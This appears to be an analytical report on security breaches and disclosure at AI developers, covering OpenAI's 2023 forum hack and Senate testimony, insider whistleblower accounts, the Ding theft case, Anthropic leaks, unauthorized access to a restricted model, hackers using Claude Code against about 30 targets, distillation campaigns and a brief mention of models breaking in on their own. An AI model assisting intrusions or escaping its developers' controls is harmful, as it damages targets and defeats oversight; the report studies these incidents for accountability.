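Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations, and may also have seen the first message of a new one. OpenAI then found that the bug might also have exposed payment information for 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The information included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards. The company took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and contacted the affected subscribers. ForkLog's *ChatGPT outage exposed subscribers' payment information* reproduces the company's announcement, dated 24 March.

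OpenAI disclosed the incident well, explaining the cause, listing its repairs and apologising. It also admitted that some data might have leaked before 20 March, although it had confirmed no such cases. Apart from that possible earlier exposure, all four dates fall within one week.

The sharp contrast with the forum breach doesn't prove that OpenAI's decision depended only on whose data was involved. Users had seen strangers' conversation titles on their own screens, so the company could not have kept the bug quiet. Outside OpenAI, only the hacker could see that someone had copied posts from the internal forum. OpenAI had customers to notify and a visible failure to explain after the bug, but neither after the forum breach.

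The bug report dealt only with user data, and OpenAI may not have discovered the forum breach by then, so the report was not misleading about the forum. But a reader could easily have taken it as a sign that OpenAI tells the public when its security fails. The company explained in detail how an accident had exposed parts of some card numbers, including the order in which its software handled requests, but for more than a year it published nothing about a deliberate theft of its research.

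### What Altman told the Senate

On 16 May 2023, between two and seven weeks after the staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), has a section on cybersecurity. OpenAI's website lists the statement as submitted on 22 June, also the date of his written answers to senators' later questions.

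Altman wrote that OpenAI maintained "strict internal security controls", regularly hired outsiders to try to break into its systems, and took account of threats from its own staff. The breach does not make any of these claims false, because companies with strict controls still get hacked. To disprove the claim about internal controls, a senator would have needed to know what "strict" meant.

Two other passages are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's silence about the breach. In one, Altman wrote that OpenAI aimed to make its security programme "as transparent as possible", and pointed to a website where customers and others could review its controls and audit reports. OpenAI had recently chosen not to tell the public or the police about a theft, though it could have said more without describing its defences. Still, a stated aim is hard to disprove, and the website may have been as useful as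 Altman implied.

In the other passage, Altman wrote that OpenAI gives outside developers access to its models through an online service, an API, instead of giving them copies, "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information stay within OpenAI". Read strictly, the sentence describes the purpose of the API, and the breach has no bearing on it because the hacker did not come in as an API customer. But a senator reading it quickly would have concluded that OpenAI's sensitive information had stayed inside the company. According to the Times, the weights and source code had stayed there, but the hacker had taken some of the "other sensitive information" a few months earlier.

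Altman also told the subcommittee that OpenAI had built controls to "prevent and monitor for model and data exfiltration" (the unauthorised copying of models or data out of the company). He did not mention that someone had recently copied data out. Of OpenAI's 2023 statements examined here, this one comes closest to being misleading. The controls may have helped OpenAI catch the hacker, or the company may have added some of them afterwards. Either way, the breach was the best available evidence of how well they worked. One sentence about a recent intrusion into a discussion forum, which OpenAI had since closed off, would have corrected the impression at little risk.

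In *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), Altman answered questions from four senators on subjects such as safety tests, copyright, children and legal liability. They did not ask about breaches, but he had another opportunity to mention the one at OpenAI. He wrote that the company's approach included "frank disclosures of risk and mitigations", but he was referring to the risks of its products, not promising to report hacks. He also supported disclosure requirements for the most capable future models, because such requirements could give policymakers "the necessary visibility" to write good rules. That position was reasonable, and policymakers writing those rules would have wanted to know about the forum breach.

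### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The main security commitment was to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", as reproduced in JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. The companies agreed to give access to the weights only to employees whose jobs required it and to set up programmes to detect insider threats.

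OpenAI's silence did not make this commitment misleading, because the commitment concerned future work and covered model weights, which the hacker had not reached. There was also little provision for checking whether OpenAI kept it. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press story, reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

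In a separate commitment that comes closer to disclosure, the companies agreed to set up or join a forum that could help them share information about "emerging risks and threats, such as attempts to circumvent safeguards", in the wording given by Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. The phrase more naturally refers to users who try to get around the restrictions on a model, though it could arguably cover a hacker who breaks into a company. Under either reading, the companies agreed only to take part in a body that could help them share such information, so OpenAI did not break the commitment by keeping quiet about an earlier theft.

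OpenAI's silence about the breach may have mattered more for what the voluntary commitments left out. When eight more companies signed up that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called weights "the most essential part of an AI system", but the security commitment did not mention algorithmic secrets. If officials had known that a hacker had recently taken research details from a leading company, they might have asked for protection of research as well, or they might have decided that weights were still the priority. OpenAI may have told some of them privately, since the Times's sources ruled out only that it had told law enforcement.

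### OpenAI's response in 2024

When the Times published its story, OpenAI emphasised that it had fixed the problem and told its board. In a statement in The Blaze, Bourgeois also rejected what Aschenbrenner had said about the company's security, including about "this incident". Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. None of these replies explained what the hacker had taken or why OpenAI was confident about the hacker's identity.

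OpenAI's executives told the board about the breach, and the directors could have challenged the decision not to make it public. According to Altman's testimony, most of them were independent, held no equity in the company and owed their duties to a non-profit whose main beneficiary was "humanity". How well they could challenge the decision depended on what executives told them, which the Times's report does not describe. In 2024 a former director, Helen Toner, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup*. OpenAI disputed her account of why the board had briefly removed him in November 2023, citing a later review. Her complaint was not about the breach, but it is a reason not to assume that the board had the full facts.

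In May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee, and in June OpenAI (2024) announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, was joining the board and would sit on the committee. Both changes to oversight came before the Times published its story, so they can't have been a response to the publicity. They may have made the board better at judging a later breach, but they did not commit the company to telling outsiders about one.

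The publicity prompted questions from Congress. On 22 July 2024, eighteen days after the story appeared, five senators wrote to Altman. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz as *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), they cited the Times and asked what protections would stop criminals or foreign adversaries from stealing "an AI model, research, or intellectual property". Their question was broader than the White House's commitment on weights and covered the kind of material the hacker had taken. They also asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. OpenAI replied, and according to CapEdge its responses included creating an "Integrity Line" for employees to report concerns. But in their twelve questions, the senators did not ask what the hacker had taken in 2023, whether there had been other breaches, or why OpenAI had not told the FBI.

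## What insiders have said, and how far to believe it

In July 2024, senators asked OpenAI whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. They already knew of one who had, Leopold Aschenbrenner, because the Times story they cited mentioned his memo to the board. A second former employee testified to the Senate that September, and interviewers have collected statements from unnamed staff at several developers. All of them describe weaker security than a reader of the companies' public statements would expect.

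An outsider who can't inspect a company's systems can still put four tests to an account like this:

- **Did the speaker have access to the facts?** An engineer may know how easily she could copy a file without knowing whether a foreign spy has copied it.
- **Is the claim specific enough to be wrong?** "Security was terrible" is compatible with almost any evidence, but "any employee could copy the weights" is not.
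- **What does the speaker gain or lose?** Someone who gives up money to speak probably believes what he says, though he may still be mistaken.
- **Does anything independent confirm it?** Two published reports that go back to the same person count as one.

The second test should be somewhat looser for security matters. Describing an unfixed flaw in detail helps thieves, so a careful insider may give a vague account.

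### Aschenbrenner's memo

In 2023, Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. In his June 2024 interview with Patel, he said that he had written an internal memo the previous year in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said he showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly called it helpful. After the unidentified "major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members.

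Aschenbrenner says that sharing the memo with the board angered the company's leaders, apparently because the board then pressed them about security. Human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing it. He says someone there also told him that it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). He conceded that he might have been more diplomatic.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Information, citing one unnamed source, reported that he was dismissed for alleged leaking and that it was unclear what he had leaked. Aschenbrenner says it was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he pressed OpenAI on what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning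 AI that can do most of the work people do) by 2027 or 2028. The company also accused him of being unforthcoming during its investigation and objected to some of his conversations with outsiders about policy.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarizes his complaint in its headline. He made a narrower claim to Patel, that OpenAI said it fired him rather than warning him because he had already received a warning over the memo. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. A month later, in the Times story carried by The Star, its spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation".

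These statements conflict less than they seem to. Bourgeois denied that Aschenbrenner's concerns led to his dismissal. Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI had punished him for taking those concerns to the board and later held the punishment against him. Both could be sincere if managers objected to his breaking the chain of command rather than to the concerns themselves. That would be an odd objection, since the board's job included overseeing the managers.

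Aschenbrenner had firsthand knowledge of his own dismissal, and his account is specific enough to check against OpenAI's personnel records. It includes a particular document, the number of people who received it and the words the company used. He was less well placed to judge the company's security as a whole, because he worked on alignment. The claim that it was "egregiously insufficient" can't be tested without the memo. He also said that managers told him security was their top priority and then declined to pay for basic measures, which he did not name.

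His financial interests give reasons both to believe him and to doubt him. He gave up equity he valued at close to $1 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. But *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he launched an investment fund in the same period as the interview, on the premise that AGI would soon transform the economy. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in the same period, he argued that America's leading AI companies measured their security against "random tech startups". By then he stood to gain if people thought that AI was valuable enough for China to steal and that he had seen this early.

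That motive can't easily explain a private memo from 2023, which brought him only a reprimand. Some former colleagues suspected that he had been preparing his next venture while still at OpenAI, but annoying management probably wouldn't have helped him start a fund. Goldman also reports that two people say they overheard him tell the head of another AI company how many GPUs (the chips used to train models) OpenAI had. He and the head of that company deny it. If it happened, it would count against his discretion, but it would hardly show that OpenAI kept its secrets well.

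Little of his account has been independently confirmed. OpenAI agrees that he raised concerns, and it does not dispute the formal warning in its quoted replies. A hacker had already taken research details from the company in the forum breach, but that doesn't establish how bad its security was when he wrote. It is reasonable to believe that he warned the board and got into trouble for it. The reason for his dismissal remains unresolved, and his verdict on OpenAI's security is the opinion of someone who was well placed to observe it but was not a security specialist.

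### Saunders's testimony

William Saunders made a more useful claim because it concerns what he could have done himself. He resigned in February 2024 (TechTarget, *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*) after three years on OpenAI's technical staff. On 17 September 2024 he testified before the same Senate subcommittee that had heard Sam Altman sixteen months earlier. He said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that for long periods, flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers "bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced AI systems including GPT-4".

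Saunders did not say that anyone had stolen a model. He also did not say what the flaws were, how long they lasted or whether OpenAI had fixed them. He predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but said that he and other employees who had resigned doubted the company would be ready in time. TechTarget's report of the hearing includes no reply from OpenAI.

Saunders was well placed to know about access because he was one of the engineers he described. He could know what his own account allowed him to reach, and could estimate how many colleagues had similar permissions. His claim is also specific enough to be disproved. OpenAI has records of who had access to what, and any of those hundreds of engineers could have said publicly that he was exaggerating.

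He asked the senators for mandatory outside testing, an independent oversight body and legal protection for whistleblowers, and a frightening story helps the case for all three. But he left by choice, so he wasn't seeking revenge for being fired, and knowingly making a false statement to Congress is a crime.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Saunders left the company eleven months later, so the flaws may have been unfixed when Altman vouched for OpenAI's internal controls before the subcommittee. If so, he gave the senators a much better impression of those controls than an engineer who worked under them had.

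The flaws would have mattered even if every OpenAI employee were trustworthy, because an outside hacker who took over one of those hundreds of accounts might have been able to reach the weights the same way.

The best candidate for confirmation comes from an unnamed former OpenAI researcher. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the firm Gladstone AI (Harris and Harris, 2025), contains his account of two security flaws. The first could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. The second, found by testers hired to look for weaknesses, would by his assessment have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. He said it was mentioned in the company's internal documents and chat channels. He also said security teams and management had heard about both flaws but left them unaddressed for months, and he did not know whether anyone had fixed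 them since.

This is very close to what Saunders told the Senate, with more detail, but the researcher could be Saunders. If he is someone else, two engineers have described the same kind of weakness, and the claim is fairly strong. Since readers can't tell, they shouldn't count the second account as confirmation.

### The Gladstone interviews

Gladstone AI, which advises US federal agencies on AI, has published two reports that rely partly on confidential interviews with developers' staff. For the first, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) spoke with more than 200 officials, experts and workers at AI companies, according to VentureBeat. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the firm had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. For the second, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former spies, special forces soldiers and AI researchers.

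The second report also looks back on the earlier interviews, and its claims vary widely in quality. The most alarming is that, according to insiders, states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The insiders may have been guessing, because they could have known this only if their companies had detected repeated thefts and concealed them. One researcher said people in his lab joked that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because spies were probably taking everything. The joke shows how little they trusted their defences, but "probably" suggests that they had not seen a theft.

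Harris and Harris say that later events justified these concerns, and list phishing attacks on OpenAI's staff, a Google engineer who took trade secrets, and Chinese break-ins at Microsoft and American broadband companies. Those cases show that Chinese spies and thieves want this kind of material, but none of them was a theft of a frontier model's weights. Regular theft could still have happened, since most well-resourced state attacks never become public, but the published evidence doesn't show that it did.

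The authors also write that the CCP has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer. They attribute a similar assessment to a former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence, who may have good reasons that he can't publish. They therefore conclude that America should assume the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret American AI companies have. That is a sensible assumption for someone designing defences, but it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding.

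A third claim, that the developers' security could not withstand an attack by a state, is much better supported. Several researchers told Harris and Harris this, though they said security had improved somewhat over the previous year. RAND had reached a similar view of the most serious state attacks from its own interviews, and Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded state programmes that target the company specifically from the threats its safeguards were meant to stop. The insiders largely agreed with their employers on this point, although the employers put it more gently and in documents that few people read.

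Another weakness of the interviews is who agreed to talk. Gladstone's reputation for taking these worries seriously would have attracted worried people. During one visit to a developer, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend that the government nationalise frontier AI research. Harris and his co-author also want a government-backed project with much tighter security, and their case depends on existing security being bad. To their credit, they print a disagreement from a former OpenAI researcher, who said his guess was that the company understood the Chinese threat perfectly well and didn't care. When Harris and his co-author don't name a developer, no company can be expected to answer the charge.

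Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, similarly told Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that security staff at the companies had told him the CCP had "probably" already penetrated those companies and could take something if it really wanted to. Current security staff would be the best witnesses available, and this is an awkward thing for them to admit. But Kokotajlo did not say who they were, how many he had spoken to or which companies employed them. Security specialists also often plan as if an intruder is already inside, so the remark may reflect that working assumption rather than evidence of a breach.

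Even the introduction published with the interview strengthens the claim, adding that the companies are "not even trying that hard to stop it". But the staff Kokotajlo quoted had described their job as making theft difficult.

Records exist that could settle much of this, but outsiders don't have them.

| Claim | What would help to settle it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI held the security memo against Aschenbrenner when it dismissed him | The formal warning and notes of the dismissal | OpenAI, possibly Aschenbrenner |
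| Hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4 | Access permissions and flaw reports up to early 2024 | OpenAI |
| A known flaw stayed open for months | The internal entry about it and the date of the fix | OpenAI |
| States regularly stole model weights | Investigations by the developers, or intelligence about the thieves | Developers and governments, if anyone |

### Old accounts, unhappy witnesses and one company

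Saunders and Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in early 2024, and the security of a fast-growing company can change completely in two years, so Saunders's testimony does not show that hundreds of engineers can take OpenAI's models today. It is still good evidence about 2023, when OpenAI was making public claims about its controls, and it gives readers some idea of how much to rely on such claims. The public did not hear it until at least seven months after he left. If today's engineers have similar worries, outsiders may not learn of them until those worries are also out of date.

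The named witnesses had also fallen out with OpenAI or lost faith in it, and people in that position may remember selectively or interpret what they saw in the worst light. However, people who complain about security are likely to end up in a dispute whether or not they are right, so the dispute alone is little evidence either way. Contented employees also have reasons to slant their accounts, since many of them own shares. A better test is whether the witness raised the concerns before the dispute. Aschenbrenner meets it, because he wrote his memo before his warning and dismissal. Saunders's testimony contains no comparable earlier document.

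The objection that the evidence concentrates on OpenAI is harder to answer. Both named first-hand accounts and the detailed story of the two flaws come from there. OpenAI may have had worse security than its rivals, or its staff may have been readier to talk after the fight over Altman's removal in November 2023. Gladstone met people from other developers, but readers usually can't tell which company a claim is about. Holden's admission that he was not personally confident Anthropic's weights were safe from a cloud partner's data-centre manager is a partial exception, but it is much less serious than what Saunders described. The insider accounts therefore support a serious criticism of OpenAI in 2023 and early 2024, but they don't show that Anthropic or Google DeepMind had the same flaws.

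### What keeps insiders quiet

Until 2024 OpenAI gave departing staff a strong financial reason not to criticise it. Kokotajlo said that when he resigned, the company asked him to sign an agreement that included a promise not to say anything negative about it. Under the paperwork, he would lose his vested equity, which he had already earned, if he did not sign within 60 days. He refused. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner just before his first shares were due to vest, so he would have received something extra for signing. He thought offering that was easier to defend than threatening to take what people already owned.

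Altman confirmed in May 2024 that the equity provision existed. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that the company "never clawed anything back", that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. OpenAI promised to change its terms. But a threat like that can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Someone deciding whether to sign had to weigh a possibly large sum against the freedom to say things that might never matter. So the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were happy with its security.

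On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Saunders later attached to his testimony. Eleven of them were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. They asked companies for four things:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of vested equity for making it.
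2. An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture that lets staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter is not itself evidence of weak security. Neel Nanda, who signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, said he had nothing in particular to warn about. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal. The argument applies well to security, because a company can leave its weights badly protected for months without necessarily breaking any law.

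The fourth request drew the most serious criticism. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that it would let safety staff publish confidential material whenever they judged it right, and that companies would then stop trusting them with sensitive information. The letter does require people to use an adequate internal and regulatory process first, if one exists. Still, he has a point about security flaws, because publishing one could lead to the theft that the whistleblower fears. Saunders took a reasonable middle course when he told senators what an engineer could have stolen but not how.

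California has since given some insiders legal protection. SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from using contracts to silence certain employees or retaliating against them for certain reports. The employee must reasonably believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The second ground may be more useful for security reports, because the act requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, including the parts on protecting unreleased weights. These developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who used it how they are responding.

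These protections are narrow. They cover employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might leave out an ordinary engineer who notices that he can copy a model. They apply to reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers or podcasts. Someone worried only that a rival could steal training methods would struggle to show a catastrophic risk.

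Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect people who report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, even if the lapse broke no law and nothing was stolen. An engineer who took Saunders's claim to a federal agency would not have to prove that a catastrophe might follow to be protected.

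## Thefts, leaks and misuse, and how each became public

William Saunders told the Senate what engineers could have taken from OpenAI, but not that anyone had taken it. In other cases somebody did take, expose or misuse something, and court papers, press reports or the companies' own statements supply at least some of the dates. These incidents fall into four kinds, according to who is at fault and who is hurt:

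- In a theft, an outsider or an employee takes something from the developer. The developer bears the loss, and if the thief took model weights, strangers may suffer too.
- In an accidental exposure, the developer itself leaves something where others can read it. It usually hurts itself, and sometimes its customers.
- When attackers compromise a supplier, they reach the developer's data or models through another company. The developer's customers may be hurt although nobody broke into the developer.
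- In misuse, a customer uses a model to harm someone else, or to copy the model's abilities.

### Thefts

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he began copying confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded more than 500 by 2 May 2023. He allegedly avoided detection by Google's monitoring software by pasting the data into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, he allegedly let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building.

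During this period Ding discussed a job as chief technology officer with one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026, after an eleven-day trial, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The secrets concerned the chips Google uses to train models and the software that makes thousands of them work together, not model weights.

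The public learned of the theft in March 2024, nearly 22 months after the first upload, when the Justice Department unsealed the indictment and announced Ding's arrest. Neither of the department's announcements gives the date Google found out. Ding still worked at Google in December 2023, seven months after the last upload, which suggests that Google had noticed nothing until about then, unless it kept him on to help an investigation.

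Google had a good reason not to announce the theft first, because a warning might have let Ding destroy evidence or leave the country. Once the FBI had the case, prosecutors decided when the public would hear about it. A developer that reports a theft to the police therefore gives up some control over publicity. OpenAI kept that control in 2023 by not telling the FBI about its forum breach. After the verdict, Google vice president Lee-Anne Mulholland said the company was "grateful to the jury", according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

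A company can also make an alleged theft public by suing, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done in its trade-secret suits. This is an unusual kind of disclosure because the company admits that it lost something in order to get compensation or stop a rival from using it. Unlike the case against Ding, which a jury has tested, a company's claims in a lawsuit are only one side's account until a court tests them.

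The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights became public when the leaker posted them openly. The case therefore doesn't show whether Meta would have disclosed a theft that wasn't already public.

### Accidental exposures

In March 2026 Anthropic kept its website content, including unpublished drafts, in a system that anyone could query without logging in. Every file that staff uploaded was public unless someone marked it private. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that this exposed close to 3,000 unpublished files. Many were old banners and logos, but the files also included a draft in which Anthropic described Claude Mythos as the most capable model it had trained, and details of a private retreat for the heads of large European companies.

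Nolan had found the files herself, according to Quartz, and two security researchers assessed them at Fortune's request. Fortune told Anthropic on Thursday 26 March, Anthropic closed the access, and Fortune published the story that evening. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration", meaning the settings of its publishing software, and said the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. That seems a fair description of what was in the files, but it does not cover how long they had been readable or who else had read them. An early look at the Mythos announcement would have been useful to a rival.

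Five days later Anthropic exposed something more valuable, the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, by uploading it to NPM, a public platform from which developers download software. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the code ran to about 500,000 lines in some 1,900 files. Somebody on X pointed out the leak before Anthropic said anything publicly. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), Anthropic had accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update, and the code revealed unreleased features and internal data on model performance.

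The leak included the "harness", the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and sets some of its limits, but not the model weights. Part of what Claude Code can do comes from the harness, so a competitor could study it to improve its own product. Although nobody had to steal anything, the loss is similar to a theft of algorithmic secrets.

Anthropic called the leak of half a million lines of Claude Code's source code "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That is accurate if a breach means that someone broke in. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, thought that somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed them. If that is correct, the safeguards were followed and still didn't prevent the leak. An early version of Claude Code had exposed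 its code in a similar way in February 2025, so Anthropic had had thirteen months to prevent a repeat.

### Compromised suppliers

The attack on Mixpanel, OpenAI's former analytics supplier, is the best-dated case among the four kinds of incident. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* dates the detection of a "smishing" campaign (deceptive text messages) to 8 November 2025. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that Mixpanel learned on 9 November that an attacker had exported data. The two dates may describe successive stages of the same discovery. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and gave it a copy of the affected data on 25 November.

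OpenAI published its notice the next day and began writing to the people affected. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* points out that Mixpanel made its statement a day after OpenAI, with less detail. OpenAI acted quickly once it knew whose data the attacker had, but by then at least seventeen days had passed since the theft. The records contained names, email addresses, rough locations and browser details, all useful for writing a convincing fake message from OpenAI. The company warned users about this risk.

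OpenAI also stated, "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems." That is accurate, but OpenAI had chosen to send its users' details to Mixpanel, and it stopped using the company after reviewing the incident. For 23 days, OpenAI's public notice mentioned only users of its API. On 19 December, OpenAI corrected it to add that the attacker had also taken records on some ChatGPT users who had contacted the help centre or logged in to the developer platform. OpenAI says it had notified these people at the same time as the others.

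The second supplier case involved Anthropic's Mythos model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos to about 40 organisations for defensive security work, because it considered the model too risky for general release (Nolan, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, 2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous person, and its evidence was strengthened by screenshots and a live demonstration that the group provided, according to The Next Web.

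One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, whose access helped the group reach Mythos. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. Reportedly, the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks but still had access to it on 23 April.

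Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems. Anthropic's August Risk Report describes contractors stealing a key, which appears to be the same incident. If so, Anthropic confirmed the main facts about four months after Bloomberg published them.

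David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, then China already had. He offered no evidence that China had done so, though a capable state probably could have, especially since thousands of people at the 40 organisations may have had access. The forum's members used the model over the internet, and no report suggests that they copied its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

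### Misuse that developers announced

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world, and a few of the attempts succeeded. In November it published a report that blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The customer misused the product and harmed the targets, but Anthropic's own secrets were not at risk. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic later cited the episode in the prospectus for its share sale.

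Anthropic has also accused rivals of distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign in which MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, targeting Claude's skill in programming and using tools. Anthropic says it identified MiniMax from technical details of the requests and the computers that sent them, and checked the timing against MiniMax's published product plans. It caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers.

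OpenAI complained of similar copying in 2026. That September, Anthropic described another case, "an industrial-scale, covert campaign to extract a model's capabilities", in a wider report on misuse, which WDBO covered. The report also described a request for help with a grant proposal for research that would make the chikungunya virus more harmful.

Developers sometimes publicise their own losses in the copying cases, because they are also the victims. MiniMax learned from answers that Claude was built to give, without having to get past the protection around the model's weights, so Anthropic could announce the campaign without admitting that anyone had broken in. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and such accusations help to justify its policy of not selling its models in China on national security grounds. Its evidence is specific and may well be right, but it comes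 from logs that outsiders cannot inspect.

### Whether companies volunteer other people's wrongdoing

The table shows who first told the public about each incident. "Discovered" refers to the AI developer, not its supplier.

| Incident | Kind | Happened | Discovered | Affected parties or officials told | Public learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights | Theft | By March 2023 | March 2023 | No date reported | March 2023 | Whoever posted the weights |
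| Google's data-centre secrets | Theft | May 2022 to spring 2023 | By March 2024 | By March 2024 (FBI) | March 2024 | Justice Department |
| Drafts on Mythos | Exposure | Until 26 March 2026 | 26 March 2026 | No date reported | 26 March 2026 | Fortune |
| Claude Code source | Exposure | By 31 March 2026 | By 31 March 2026 | No date reported | By 31 March 2026 | A post on X |
| OpenAI users' data at Mixpanel | Supplier | By 9 November 2025 | By 25 November 2025 | From 26 November 2025 (users) | 26 November 2025 | OpenAI |
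| Access to Mythos | Supplier | From 7 April 2026 | No date reported | No date reported | 21 April 2026 | Bloomberg |
| Hackers using Claude Code | Misuse | By September 2025 | September 2025 | No date reported | November 2025 | Anthropic |
| MiniMax's copying of Claude | Misuse | No date reported | While under way | No date reported | 2026 | Anthropic |

Developers were the first to disclose three of the eight incidents, and in all three they could blame someone else. Reporters, prosecutors and internet users revealed the other five. This fits the suspicion that companies disclose other people's wrongdoing more readily than breaches of their own security.

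The five incidents that others disclosed first are weaker evidence of concealment than they seem, because in most of them the developer had little chance to speak first. The leaker published LLaMA's weights, Fortune ran its story on the day it alerted Anthropic, and Google had a criminal investigation to protect. Nobody has reported how long Anthropic knew about the Claude Code leak before the post on X, or about the access to Mythos before Bloomberg called. In none of the eight incidents is it clear that the developer knew of its own compromise, was free to announce it and chose not to. OpenAI did make that choice about its forum breach, which is not among the eight, but one decision in 2023 doesn't show that the practice is common across the industry.

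Developers have also sometimes disclosed problems that were their own fault. OpenAI published a detailed account of its ChatGPT bug, and Anthropic disclosed the gap in its bioweapons filters. Anthropic's disclosure is the stronger example, because users had already seen the effects of the ChatGPT bug. In 2026, developers also reported break-ins by their own models.

Who holds the evidence partly explains this pattern. Only Anthropic can read what its customers ask Claude to do, so if it hadn't disclosed the hackers' use of Claude, their targets might have known about the attacks but not that Claude was involved. News of misuse will therefore usually come from the developer, regardless of how open it is about other things, while news of a theft can also come from the thief, the police or a colleague.

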